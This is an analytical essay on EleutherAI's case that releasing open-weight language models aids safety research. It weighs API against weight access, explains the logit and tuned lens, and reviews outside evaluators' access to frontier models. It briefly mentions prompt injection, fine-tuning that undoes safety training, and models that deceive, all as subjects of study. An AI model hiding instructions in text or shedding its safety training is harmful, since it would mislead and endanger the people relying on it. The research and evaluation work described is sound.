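# EleutherAI's argument that releasing large language models serves safety research

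## What EleutherAI released and the reasons it gave

EleutherAI is a non-profit AI research institute that began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao, wanted to build a public counterpart to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had just announced but did not distribute. Over the next two years, the volunteers trained three families of language models, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, and released them for anyone to download.

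EleutherAI argued that releasing its models would help safety research, because people who want to understand and control AI systems need large models to work on, and a few companies held nearly all of them. It also argued that withholding one more model would not keep the technology from anyone dangerous. OpenAI had similar worries but had drawn the opposite conclusion, reasoning that nobody can recall a model once it is public.

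### Models, weights and APIs

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. To write, it picks one of the likelier options, adds it to the text and calculates again. OpenAI trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The model could also answer questions, summarise and translate to some degree, because ordinary web text contains many examples of people doing those things, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

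The calculation uses a very long list of numbers, the model's parameters, which start out random. During training, a procedure repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the words that actually follow, across billions of words, and slightly adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. The final numbers are called the model's weights. People don't write them by hand, and they can't tell what the model will do just by reading them. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out how a model produces its outputs by examining its internal computations.

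Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which was 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and 175 billion for GPT-3. Size mattered in these years because researchers had found that performance improves with it along a power law, so multiplying the parameters by a fixed factor cuts the prediction error by a roughly fixed proportion. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, the paper on EleutherAI's largest model, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) counted this among the most consequential findings in the field. A team that knew how to build a small model could roughly forecast how well a much larger one would predict text.

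A trained model's weights are numbers stored in a file. GPT-J has six billion parameters, which take up twelve gigabytes at two bytes each. According to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021), its co-developer Aran Komatsuzaki told users that any hardware with a bit more than 12GB of memory could in principle run it. Anyone who has the file can run the model privately, inspect every intermediate step of its calculation, change the weights, fine-tune it (train it further on text they choose), or give the file to someone else.

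An API, or application programming interface, gives outsiders much less. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send in text and get text back. The developer can see the requests, filter the answers and close accounts. OpenAI (2024) later reported that it had worked with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without going through OpenAI. But an API also keeps honest researchers from examining the model's internals.

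### How OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it released only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

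OpenAI then carried out a "staged release", its term for publishing a family of models gradually and assessing the effects after each step. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a full-sized copy. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, and Synced reported it the same day in *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). Partners at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72, so OpenAI judged that releasing the full model added little. Other partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

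OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and instead offered access through an API, which it opened on 11 June 2020 as a private test that people had to apply to join. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for its research, the models were too large and expensive for most outsiders to run anyway, and an API let it respond to misuse, whereas nobody can adjust access to an open-source model that turns out to have harmful uses. Academics could apply for access to study the models. Tens of thousands did, and OpenAI began with "a very limited number". It also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, as VentureBeat reported.

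### The releases and their sponsors

EleutherAI started as a response to that decision, and partly as a joke. Leahy told VentureBeat that he had playfully suggested on a Discord server that somebody should replicate GPT-3. Gao and Black took the suggestion seriously. Leahy had already tried to replicate GPT-2 on his own, using chips that a Google research programme provided. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), few of the others came from academic machine learning; most were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

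OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data, so EleutherAI's volunteers first assembled their own dataset, the Pile. *The Pile* (Gao et al., 2021) describes the dataset as 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, books, film subtitles, Wikipedia and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. EleutherAI then trained all its GPT-style models on the Pile.

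| Release | Date | Size | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 1 January 2021 | 825 GiB of text | (dataset only) |
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters | Google's TPU chips |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters | Google's TPU chips, for about five weeks |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion parameters | 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs from CoreWeave, for about 1,830 hours |

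When released, each model was the largest English model anyone could download that used the "decoder-only" design of GPT-2 and GPT-3. (Phang and colleagues leave out an 11-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which did worse than much smaller models.) The models were small compared with private ones. The larger GPT-Neo had about a sixty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters, and GPT-NeoX-20B had about a ninth. GPT-J did roughly as well on standard tests as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size, but the full GPT-3 did much better than any EleutherAI model. Black and colleagues found that, without seeing any worked examples, GPT-J correctly answered 17 per cent of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, GPT-NeoX-20B 26 per cent and the largest GPT-3 41 per cent.

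Google supplied EleutherAI's volunteers with the chips to train GPT-Neo and GPT-J, through the same research programme that had helped Leahy earlier. It is unclear what Google thought it was getting in return. When GPT-J appeared, Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's original GPT-2 announcement, wondered in his newsletter who at Google was providing the compute and what they thought of the project (Clark, 2021, *Import AI 253*). The supply was generous but not enough for a model of GPT-3's size, which EleutherAI estimated would take more than two years to train on those chips.

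CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, set more explicit terms. It offered the group enough GPUs (graphics chips, which also suit AI training) for a model on the scale of GPT-3. EleutherAI's one-year retrospective reproduces the announcement that Stella Biderman, later the lead scientist on GPT-NeoX-20B, made to members in January 2021. In exchange, the group would thank CoreWeave "very loudly", make a smaller and cheaper version of the finished model, and publish the weights. Neither side would pay the other. Biderman added that the company was excited about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

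CoreWeave wanted an open model that its customers could run on its machines. After a worldwide shortage of GPUs, the model it got had 20 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. On 2 February 2022 CoreWeave (2022) announced GooseAI, a joint venture with the start-up Anlatan that sold access to the model, GPT-NeoX-20B, through an API and promised savings of over 70 per cent against better-known services. For a week this API was the only way to use GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest open model in the world at the time. The public download followed, under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. EleutherAI (2022) described the delay as a thank-you to its compute donors.

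### Where the group set out its reasons

The volunteers always had motives besides safety. The retrospective calls safety research "always a primary motivation", but it also describes a hobby project that people joined during the pandemic because it was fun. Phang and colleagues described the original goal more broadly, saying that the public should be able to use and study a model like GPT-3 and that its dangers should not be hidden from the public. In a later statement to the US Senate, Biderman mentioned innovation as well as research on the models' limitations and biases. These other motives don't affect whether the safety argument is sound.

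Leahy outlined this argument to VentureBeat in early 2021, before any of the models came out, so it was not an excuse invented afterwards. He said convincing digital text was getting cheaper as part of an "inevitable trend" that EleutherAI could not derail by releasing or withholding a model. He argued that anyone who wanted to flood the internet with extremist views would find it cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm than to use a model. But the group could have some influence on who got to study the technology. If academics and others without much money had a model, they could investigate its faults, and EleutherAI could do its own safety research, "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs".

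The blog post *Why Release a Large Language Model?* is EleutherAI's fullest early statement of its reasons. It was online by 14 June 2021, when Clark linked to it beneath an item on GPT-J. Black and colleagues credit it to Leahy, who wrote on the group's behalf.

EleutherAI first argued that some important safety research is possible only with access to large trained models. Interpretability work in particular requires the model itself, and small models are not always enough because some abilities appear only at larger sizes. The post's example is the ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. The group also took very seriously the possibility that the first AI system powerful enough to transform society would be a scaled-up transformer (the network design behind all the GPT models) with no radically new idea in it. If so, the models of 2021 were early, weak members of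 the family that would later become dangerous, and that was the time to study them. GPT-3 had been around for a year without catastrophe, which the group took as good evidence that models of its size could not end the world. But EleutherAI would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

EleutherAI also claimed in the post that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment OpenAI published the paper on it, because the paper showed how simple such a model is to build. The group argued that anyone with enough money could then follow, and said OpenAI itself expected a lead of about six months at best. As evidence, it listed six systems from other well-funded developers and cited its own work, reasoning that if volunteers with donated chips could do this, just about anyone could.

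EleutherAI also expected the top 1 per cent of dangerous actors to cause more than 99 per cent of the damage. Its reasoning seems to be that these few actors are very capable and can get the technology without help, so withholding a model mostly keeps it from researchers and from people who would have done little damage with it. EleutherAI did not say in quite these words that the most dangerous actors could get the technology without help, and it gave no calculation for either percentage.

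The post ends with propaganda and disinformation. EleutherAI thought that society's ways of establishing what is true were already very vulnerable to troll farms and social media recommendation systems, and that language models were only the latest tool for exploiting this. It compared them to Photoshop, because nobody dealt with faked photographs by banning the program or restricting research on image manipulation. It considered keeping a model behind a paid API close to "security theatre", a measure that costs a large company almost nothing and lets it claim to contribute to safety. Most of this applies the point about unstoppable spread to propaganda and disinformation.

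In the 2022 GPT-NeoX-20B paper, Black and colleagues listed seven studies of the limits and ethics of language models that earlier public releases, by EleutherAI and others, had made possible. They also addressed more directly the concern that a release speeds up AI development in general. They expected this effect to be small because the organisations pushing hardest already had stronger models, and the most valuable piece of knowledge, that scaling up works, was already public. They thought the release would mostly help researchers in small laboratories, who had no comparable model. They called this a "differential impact" and made it a key factor in the decision to release.

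EleutherAI observed that people who argue against releasing large models want others not to use them, but don't propose to stop using such models themselves. It argued that a company or government rich enough to train a large model is far more likely to do large-scale harm with it than a random individual is.

The same paper is more careful about what a release could achieve. GPT-NeoX-20B "is not the system we need to align", its authors wrote, alignment being research into making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. They hoped that it could serve as a platform for experiments whose results "might generalize". And they wrote that the case for release depended crucially on the particular circumstances, so that others thinking of releasing powerful models should decide for themselves what to release, how and when. (Leahy and Black soon left to found Conjecture,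 an alignment company that does not publish its models by default.)

### The argument in six premises

Put together, the interview, the post and the paper give an argument with six premises:

1. Some important safety research is possible only for people who have a large model's weights.
2. Researchers outside the leading companies would do that research if they had the weights.
3. What they learned from the models of 2021 and 2022 would carry over to later, more dangerous systems.
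4. The ability to build such models would spread anyway, to dangerous actors among others, whatever EleutherAI did.
5. A release helps researchers with little money more than it helps leading labs or attackers.
6. Models of this size are not yet capable of causing a catastrophe.

The conclusion is that releasing these models does more good than harm. EleutherAI never numbered its reasons this way, and it mostly took premise 2 for granted. But the argument needs all six premises, or something close to them, and they support the conclusion in different ways.

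Premise 4, the one people tend to remember, implies little on its own. Suppose everyone who might want a model like GPT-J would have one within months whatever EleutherAI did. Then the release hardly changes what an attacker can do, so it does little harm. But the premise gives no reason to think the release does any good. If anything, it gives a reason for doubt, because safety researchers would also have got their model without EleutherAI's help.

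EleutherAI could resolve this by distinguishing the "well funded actors", who were sure to acquire large models, from people who were not. A doctoral student was not going to train a rival to GPT-3 and would have only whatever access a company chose to sell. On this reading, premise 4 is about people with money and premise 5 is about people without it. Both premises are needed to show that a release would matter to researchers but not to attackers.

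Premise 6 gives a separate reason to think the harm is limited. If a model cannot cause a catastrophe, releasing it will not cause one, even if nobody else would have built a similar model. The group plainly did not think premise 4 was enough on its own. Otherwise it would have had no reason to hold back the model with a quadrillion parameters, which by the same reasoning someone would have built eventually.

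The benefit depends on premises 1 to 3 all being true. If an API is enough for the research that matters, releasing the weights adds nothing to it. If the weights are essential but nobody outside the companies does the research, the release doesn't help either. And if people do the research but their findings hold only for the small models they studied, they have learned something about GPT-J without making any later system safer. Premise 3 matters less for research on models already in use. Showing that a model leaks private data from its training text, for example, is useful whether or not the finding applies to future models. Black and colleagues drew much the same line between AI ethics, which deals with current technology, and alignment, which they described as mainly concerned with future systems far more capable than today's. EleutherAI wanted its releases to serve both, but the benefit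 for alignment depends on premise 3, and the group claimed only that the results might generalise.

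## Which safety research needs a model's weights

Premise 1 is stricter than the sentence it comes from. EleutherAI wrote that some safety research "can only be done with access to large, pretrained models", but people who used GPT-3 through OpenAI's API also had a form of such access. In its post, EleutherAI asked for "the actual underlying model" only for interpretability. Whether other research also needs the weights depends on what an API gives researchers, which varies considerably.

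### Five levels of access

The most basic API returns only text. That is enough to show that a model can do something harmful, because one example is proof, but not to measure how likely the model was to write something else. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give an example in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* A camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model's text fits the physical world, researchers would compare the probability of an odd but workable filling (leaves) with that of an impossible one (water). If the API returns only the most likely word, and that word is neither of these, they can't make the comparison.

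Some APIs also return output probabilities, the numbers the model assigned to the words it might have written next. If an API returns the probabilities they need, researchers can make the comparison above or estimate how confident a model is in a medical diagnosis. Asking the model to state its confidence in words is a poor substitute, because the figure it writes may not match the probability it calculated. Output probabilities don't show how the model would behave after more training. Safety training sometimes leaves a harmful ability dormant, and the finished model may show little sign of it.

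Researchers need to fine-tune a model to look for dormant abilities. A company can offer this through an API by training a private copy on its own machines with examples the customer uploads, then letting the customer send questions to the copy. An outsider could use this to test whether a few hundred harmless-looking examples are enough to undo a model's safety training. But the outsider would see only the behaviour before and after, and could not locate the change inside the network.

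At the next level of access, researchers can read activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model calculates while processing text. Gradients show how much a chosen score would rise or fall if a number in the calculation changed slightly. Researchers use activations to train a "probe", a small classifier meant to detect signs of, say, dishonesty. They use gradients to search systematically for prompts that make the model misbehave, which is far quicker than guessing. Experiments on cause and effect require changing activations as well as reading them. The researcher overwrites an activation partway through the calculation and checks whether the answer changes.

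Researchers with the full weights can do all of this and keep the file for as long as they like. They can change the weights too, as some did when they edited individual facts in GPT-J. But to find out which documents produced a given behaviour, they also need the training data.

Real APIs don't always follow this order. A company may sell fine-tuning but hide the probabilities. The usual terms are coarser. "Black-box" access covers only inputs and outputs, "white-box" access covers everything inside the model, and "grey-box" access covers whatever lies between. Writers disagree about where fine-tuning belongs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists it with the white-box methods. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls it grey-box if the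 customer supplies only the data, and white-box if the customer can also choose what the training rewards.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined how often safety research needs the deeper levels of access by recording how the teams behind 66 safety papers had accessed the models they studied.

| Kind of research | Papers | Own organisation's model | API only | Openly released model | Mixed |
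|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation of abilities and safety | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Robustness to attacks and unusual inputs | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

None of the 44 papers on interpretability or alignment relied on an API alone. This supports EleutherAI's argument, but less strongly than it seems to. Bucknall and Trager drew their sample from the publications of five AI companies and research groups, plus papers citing them, so it leans towards researchers who already had access to weights and no reason to work without them. Nearly three quarters of the alignment papers also used fine-tuning, which an API could in principle have supplied. The interpretability papers are better evidence, since that research mostly involved reading or changing the model's internals. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that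 "you'd need everything" for interpretability at the current level of understanding.

### A worked example: the logit lens

The logit lens is a simple interpretability technique, and it shows concretely what an API leaves out. A GPT-style model processes text in a stack of layers. At the position where the next word will go, it keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds a correction to that list:

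`h(k+1) = h(k) + F(k+1)`

Here h(k) is the hidden state after layer k, and F(k+1) is the correction that the next layer adds. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The scores are called logits. The logit lens carries out these two final steps early, on the hidden state of a layer in the middle:

`LogitLens(k) = LayerNorm[h(k)] × W`

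LayerNorm, the model's final normalisation, subtracts the average of the numbers from each of them and divides by their standard deviation. Real models then apply some learned adjustments, which the example below leaves out. W is the output matrix, with one column for each word in the vocabulary. The result is the scores the model would give if every later layer added nothing.

Suppose a toy model is given the prompt "The opposite of hot is". It has three layers, a hidden state of four numbers and a vocabulary of three words: "cold", "warm" and "the". The columns of W, with illustrative values, are (1, 0.5, −1, −0.5) for "cold", (1, −0.5, −0.5, 0) for "warm" and (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) for "the".

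After layer 2 the hidden state is (5, 1, 1, 5). Its average is 3, and subtracting that leaves (2, −2, −2, 2). The standard deviation is 2, so dividing by it gives (1, −1, −1, 1). To score a word, the model multiplies each of these four numbers by the matching number in the word's column and adds the results. "Warm" gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 2, "cold" gets 1 and "the" gets 0. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. "Warm" gets 7.39 / (2.72 + 7.39 + 1), or 67 per cent.

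| After layer | Hidden state | Normalised | Scores for cold, warm, the | Probabilities (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0, 1, 2 | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| 2 | (5, 1, 1, 5) | (1, −1, −1, 1) | 1, 2, 0 | 24%, 67%, 9% |
| 3 | (7, 7, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 3, 1, 0 | 84%, 11%, 4% |

After layer 1, the leading candidate is just a common word. After layer 2, it is "warm", which is about temperature but wrong. Layer 3 changes it to "cold", the correct word, and an interpretability researcher would want to know what in layer 3 caused the change.

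A text-only API would return one word, "cold", though some APIs might add the percentages in the last row. The logit lens needs the hidden states from the rows above and the matrix W, and the API returns neither. The researcher can't work out the hidden states from the answer either, because different states can lead to the same answer. For example, a second model's state after layer 2 could already be (7, 7, 1, 1), and its third layer could add four zeros. It would give the same answer to this prompt, with the same probabilities, even though "warm" was never in the lead. The same applies to larger, real models such as GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers and a hidden state of 6,144 numbers.

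A pseudonymous blogger introduced the logit lens in 2020 after trying it on GPT-2, where it works reasonably well, but it did not work on GPT-Neo. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows a passage on which the lens gives no sensible predictions for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo before layer 21. On two other models, BLOOM and a small version of Meta's OPT, the lens's top guess in more than half the layers was often the word the model had last read.

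They fixed this with the tuned lens, which first passes each hidden state through a learned translation, A × h(k) + b, with a separate matrix A and offset b for each layer. They trained each translation to match the model's final predictions as closely as possible, over 250 steps of about 262,000 word fragments each. This meant reading hidden states at about 65 million fragments per model, so an API that returned a few activations on request would have been little help. The tuned lens worked on models up to the size of GPT-NeoX-20B. Tracking how a model's predictions changed from layer to layer could also reveal prompt injection, often with near-perfect accuracy. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in the text a model reads.

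The lens requires access to a model's internals, but inventing it didn't require EleutherAI's models, because OpenAI had already released GPT-2's weights. However, anyone who had tried the lens only on GPT-2 could easily have taken it for a general method. Researchers needed the weights of a second model family to discover that it wasn't.

### Three problems with closed models

EleutherAI's argument is easiest to make for interpretability research. Michaelov and colleagues go further and argue that closed models are a poor basis for most scientific claims about language models, including claims about behaviour alone. One of the ten authors, Catherine Arnett, works at EleutherAI, which has a stake in the conclusion. The other nine are at universities, and the argument rests mostly on facts about commercial products that anyone can check.

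A company can change a model without renaming it. On a test of identifying prime numbers, the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60 per cent between their March and June 2023 versions. Companies also retire old models. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are gone, so nobody can repeat the experiments run on them.

The credit assignment problem arises because customers use a language model through a product that may add a hidden system prompt, a filter on the answers, a web search or a calculator. If the product does arithmetic well, the ability may come from the language model or from the calculator. If it refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter that somebody could remove.

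They use "the information restriction problem" to mean that closed models don't return much of what researchers need, such as the probabilities in the Marissa example. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned grammar would ideally compare the probabilities it assigns to a correct sentence and a slightly altered, incorrect one. Asking the model which sentence is correct also measures how well it answers questions, which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

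Michaelov and colleagues ask which research goals a closed model can serve, and compare it with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some model can do a thing | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle, if the company solves the versioning problem | Yes |
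| Comparing models | Only in principle; credit assignment is a problem too | Yes |
| Explaining a model from its behaviour | Only in principle; all three problems apply | Yes |
| Explaining a model from its internals | No | Sometimes; it may also take training data or code |

The first row covers more safety research than it seems to. Much of the work on harms consists of showing that a model can deceive someone or will produce a biased or dangerous answer. Michaelov and colleagues accept this, and say that even a single demonstration of a harmful pattern can matter immediately in the real world. The credit assignment problem also matters much less when the concern is the product itself. If millions of people use a chatbot with filters, a researcher who wants to know how it affects them should test it with the filters on.

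The "no" in the last row has a different weakness. Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model as a system that takes in text and gives out text, so by definition nobody can study its internals. The table covers what companies sell, and little of what they could offer if they chose to.

### Access without release

Critics of open release can build a good case on that gap, starting with the fact that much safety research works well through an API. A third of the evaluation papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample used nothing else, and one of the researchers they interviewed still saw "lots of low-hanging fruit" in studying inputs and outputs. Black-box testing even has some advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, points out that black-box results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, and that the same test works on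 any system whatever its design. An API can also give outsiders a much stronger model than any they could download. In 2021, for example, someone studying abilities that only the largest models had was better off with API access to GPT-3 than with the weights of GPT-J.

Research that needs access to a model's internals may not require the developer to release the weights. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers let people use a model under controls on what they can do with it, without giving them enough information to copy or modify it freely. For interpretability, outside researchers could write a program to perform their analysis and send it to the developer, who would run it on the private model and return the results. The developer could also give trusted researchers accounts with deeper access to the model.

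The logit lens fits this scheme well. In the toy example, the researcher wants nine percentages, which the developer could quickly calculate and send without revealing any hidden states or the matrix W. Even the tuned lens could run this way if the developer were willing to provide the computing time.

Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access, but their paper contains perhaps the best support for the critics. They describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. Their table of auditing techniques shows that such access permits every method that works on the model itself, including gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and interpretability. Only copying the parameters is listed as requiring true white-box access. The NDIF remote research service already offers similar access, letting outsiders work on the internals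 of models that run on someone else's machines, though the models it hosts are open-weight.

Shevlane also explained why the compromise of publishing a model with something held back tends to fail. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would say offensive things, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online. Shevlane thought there was no "sweet spot" at which people know enough to use a technology well and too little to misuse it. Like OpenAI, he also preferred a service because the developer can switch off a feature that turns out to be dangerous.

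If this is right, the phrase "can only be done" is false as a statement about technique, because the mathematics of interpretability doesn't require researchers to have their own copy of the weights.

One technical limit on structured access is that results from inside a model can reveal its design, which companies guard. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that output probabilities alone can reveal the size of a model's hidden state. The people Bucknall and Trager interviewed disagreed about how much researchers could learn without such leaks. One thought that outsiders could map where a model processes information without seeing the underlying numbers. Another thought that any useful tool would expose a good deal of the architecture. But a company could handle this risk with contracts and supervised access, so the risk doesn't make structured access impossible.

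### What companies have offered

EleutherAI can reply that structured access helps only if somebody provides it. A research group that needs a company's permission is less free to choose its own questions than a group with its own copy of the model. Bucknall and Trager propose giving the most trusted researchers sensitive details on condition that they keep them secret, and concede that this could limit what people publish. Shevlane counts a company's power to cut off access as a safety feature, which it is, but the company can use it to stop an inconvenient study as easily as to stop a dangerous customer. A company can also end research without meaning to, as OpenAI did to every line of research that depended on the original GPT-3 models when it retired them.

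Shevlane anticipated the complaint about power. He argues first that giving everyone a technology doesn't give everyone a say in how people use it. If handcuffs became freely available, the police would still be the ones making arrests. That is a fair point about society at large, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to look inside GPT-3. His second argument is more relevant to researchers. He says governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and could require companies to let outsiders run interpretability tests. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a post from the AI governance research centre GovAI, likewise suggests that governments could require widely used models to be open to outside study. Bucknall and Trager propose a "research API" with stable versions, output scores, fine-tuning and families of related models, and suggest that an independent board decide who gets access.

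These are good proposals, but none of them existed in 2021, and they did not become normal practice in the years that followed. Seven of the twelve researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed, all based mainly at universities, said that the access they could get often decided which projects they took on. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) still recommended that policymakers create an independently run access programme.

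Access has become worse in some respects. Michaelov and colleagues write that the early GPT-3 API and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 model let researchers request the probability of words they chose. They know of no closed model that has offered this since, and of none whose internal states outsiders can read.

Much of the recent discussion concerns outside checks on whether frontier models, the most capable at a given date, have dangerous abilities. Charnock and colleagues report that companies have at times let outside evaluators fine-tune a model, adjust how it selects words, or see output probabilities. Companies have given official testers more access. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American governments' AI testing bodies several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how these work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that two non-profit evaluators, METR and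 Apollo Research, have had deeper access than usual in pilot projects. It also finds that access depends on the developer's discretion, and that grey-box and white-box access are "currently highly limited".

Most outside evaluators still get only brief black-box access, sometimes with a view of the model's written reasoning. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, they had about a week. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case in which outside evaluators tried full white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information, so they may have missed access that a company allowed in private. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now commit to giving evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code doesn't define, and at least 20 working days for most tests. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access would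 meet the code's minimum standard.

All of this is for testing whether a model is safe to sell, not for research such as a doctoral student's study of how language models store facts. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, ran a taskforce on third-party access to closed frontier models and limited the resulting paper to evaluation companies and independent researchers (RUSI 2026). RUSI's commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier* identifies three groups whose access is at issue: governments, independent safety and security evaluators, and cybersecurity researchers. It does not list people who study how models work in general. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns that the gap in access between company staff and outside safety researchers may grow, and urges safety groups to prioritise closing it.

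### How much of "can only be done" survives

The claim holds up well for research that examines the inside of a large language model, as a description of the access outsiders had. From the day EleutherAI published its post until at least early 2026, they generally had to use a model whose weights somebody had published. A few may have had private arrangements, but everyone else had no service to apply to, however good their reasons. Black and colleagues made the point in this more modest form in 2022, when they described the secrecy around weights as largely a limit on researchers outside the few organisations that had the best models.

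Put this way, premise 1 is true because of choices companies have made, and different choices could make it false. If a leading developer let independent researchers run their own code on a model's internals, on fair terms and for years at a time, the case for releasing weights would be much weaker. A release would still have some value because researchers wouldn't need permission, but it would no longer be the only way for them to study the model's internals.

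The claim that safety research needs a model's weights is much weaker for behavioural research. An API is enough to demonstrate a harm and to run many evaluations, unless someone needs to repeat them exactly after the company has changed the model. Having the weights makes this research more reliable and easier to check, which is a smaller benefit than EleutherAI claimed.

The claim that safety research needs large models requires separate justification. Bucknall and Trager quote EleutherAI's argument and note that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic often justify building ever bigger models in the same way. Yet they found that most interpretability research in 2023 used toy models, some with a single layer, because the techniques were too immature and too costly for the largest models. A university can train a one-layer model by itself. Interpretability researchers did need weights, but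 they needed EleutherAI's only for questions they could not answer using a toy model or GPT-2.

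## What researchers did with GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX

Interpretability researchers outside the companies needed somebody to publish weights. Premise 2 simply assumes that these researchers would do much safety research once they had the weights. In 2022, Black and colleagues at EleutherAI offered some evidence, writing that the benefits of release "are not hypothetical" and pointing to the seven studies they credited to earlier public releases.

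### The seven cited works

Black and colleagues meant releases by anyone, so a study of OpenAI's GPT-2 supports their argument, but two of the seven works don't. *Multimodal datasets* by Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examines misogyny, pornography and stereotypes in collections of images and captions. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* by Zhang, Jagielski and colleagues (2021) measures how much a model's predictions about a document depend on having seen that document in training. A model already trained by someone else would not have helped, because the researchers had to compare models that had seen the document with models that hadn't. They trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the examples.

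Two more works used published models from groups other than EleutherAI. The blog post that introduced the logit lens in 2020, before GPT-Neo existed, used GPT-2. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) studied how repeated text in the training data leads to leaks. They used two small models from Stanford's Mistral project and three models of 1.5 billion parameters from other research teams.

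Only three of the seven papers used EleutherAI's models. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions meant to elicit popular misconceptions, and tested it on GPT-Neo and GPT-J, OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, and UnifiedQA, a question-answering model the Allen Institute for AI built on Google's T5. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how much training text a model will reproduce word for word. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores a fact and tried to change that fact.

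| Work | Models studied | Any from EleutherAI? | Did it need a model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens post | GPT-2 | No | Yes |
| Birhane and colleagues | None (a study of datasets) | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-3, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, UnifiedQA | Yes | No, text output is enough |
| Zhang and colleagues | Their own small models | No | They trained their own |
| Kandpal and colleagues | Mistral and three others | No | Not strictly; they needed output probabilities and the training data |
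| Carlini and colleagues | Mainly GPT-Neo and GPT-J | Yes | Not strictly; they needed text output and the training data |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Yes | Yes |

The list is decent evidence that public releases help research, since five of the seven works used published language models. It is weak evidence that EleutherAI's own releases help, because only one of the three works that used them, the one by Meng and colleagues, needed access to a model's internals.

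### Memorised training data

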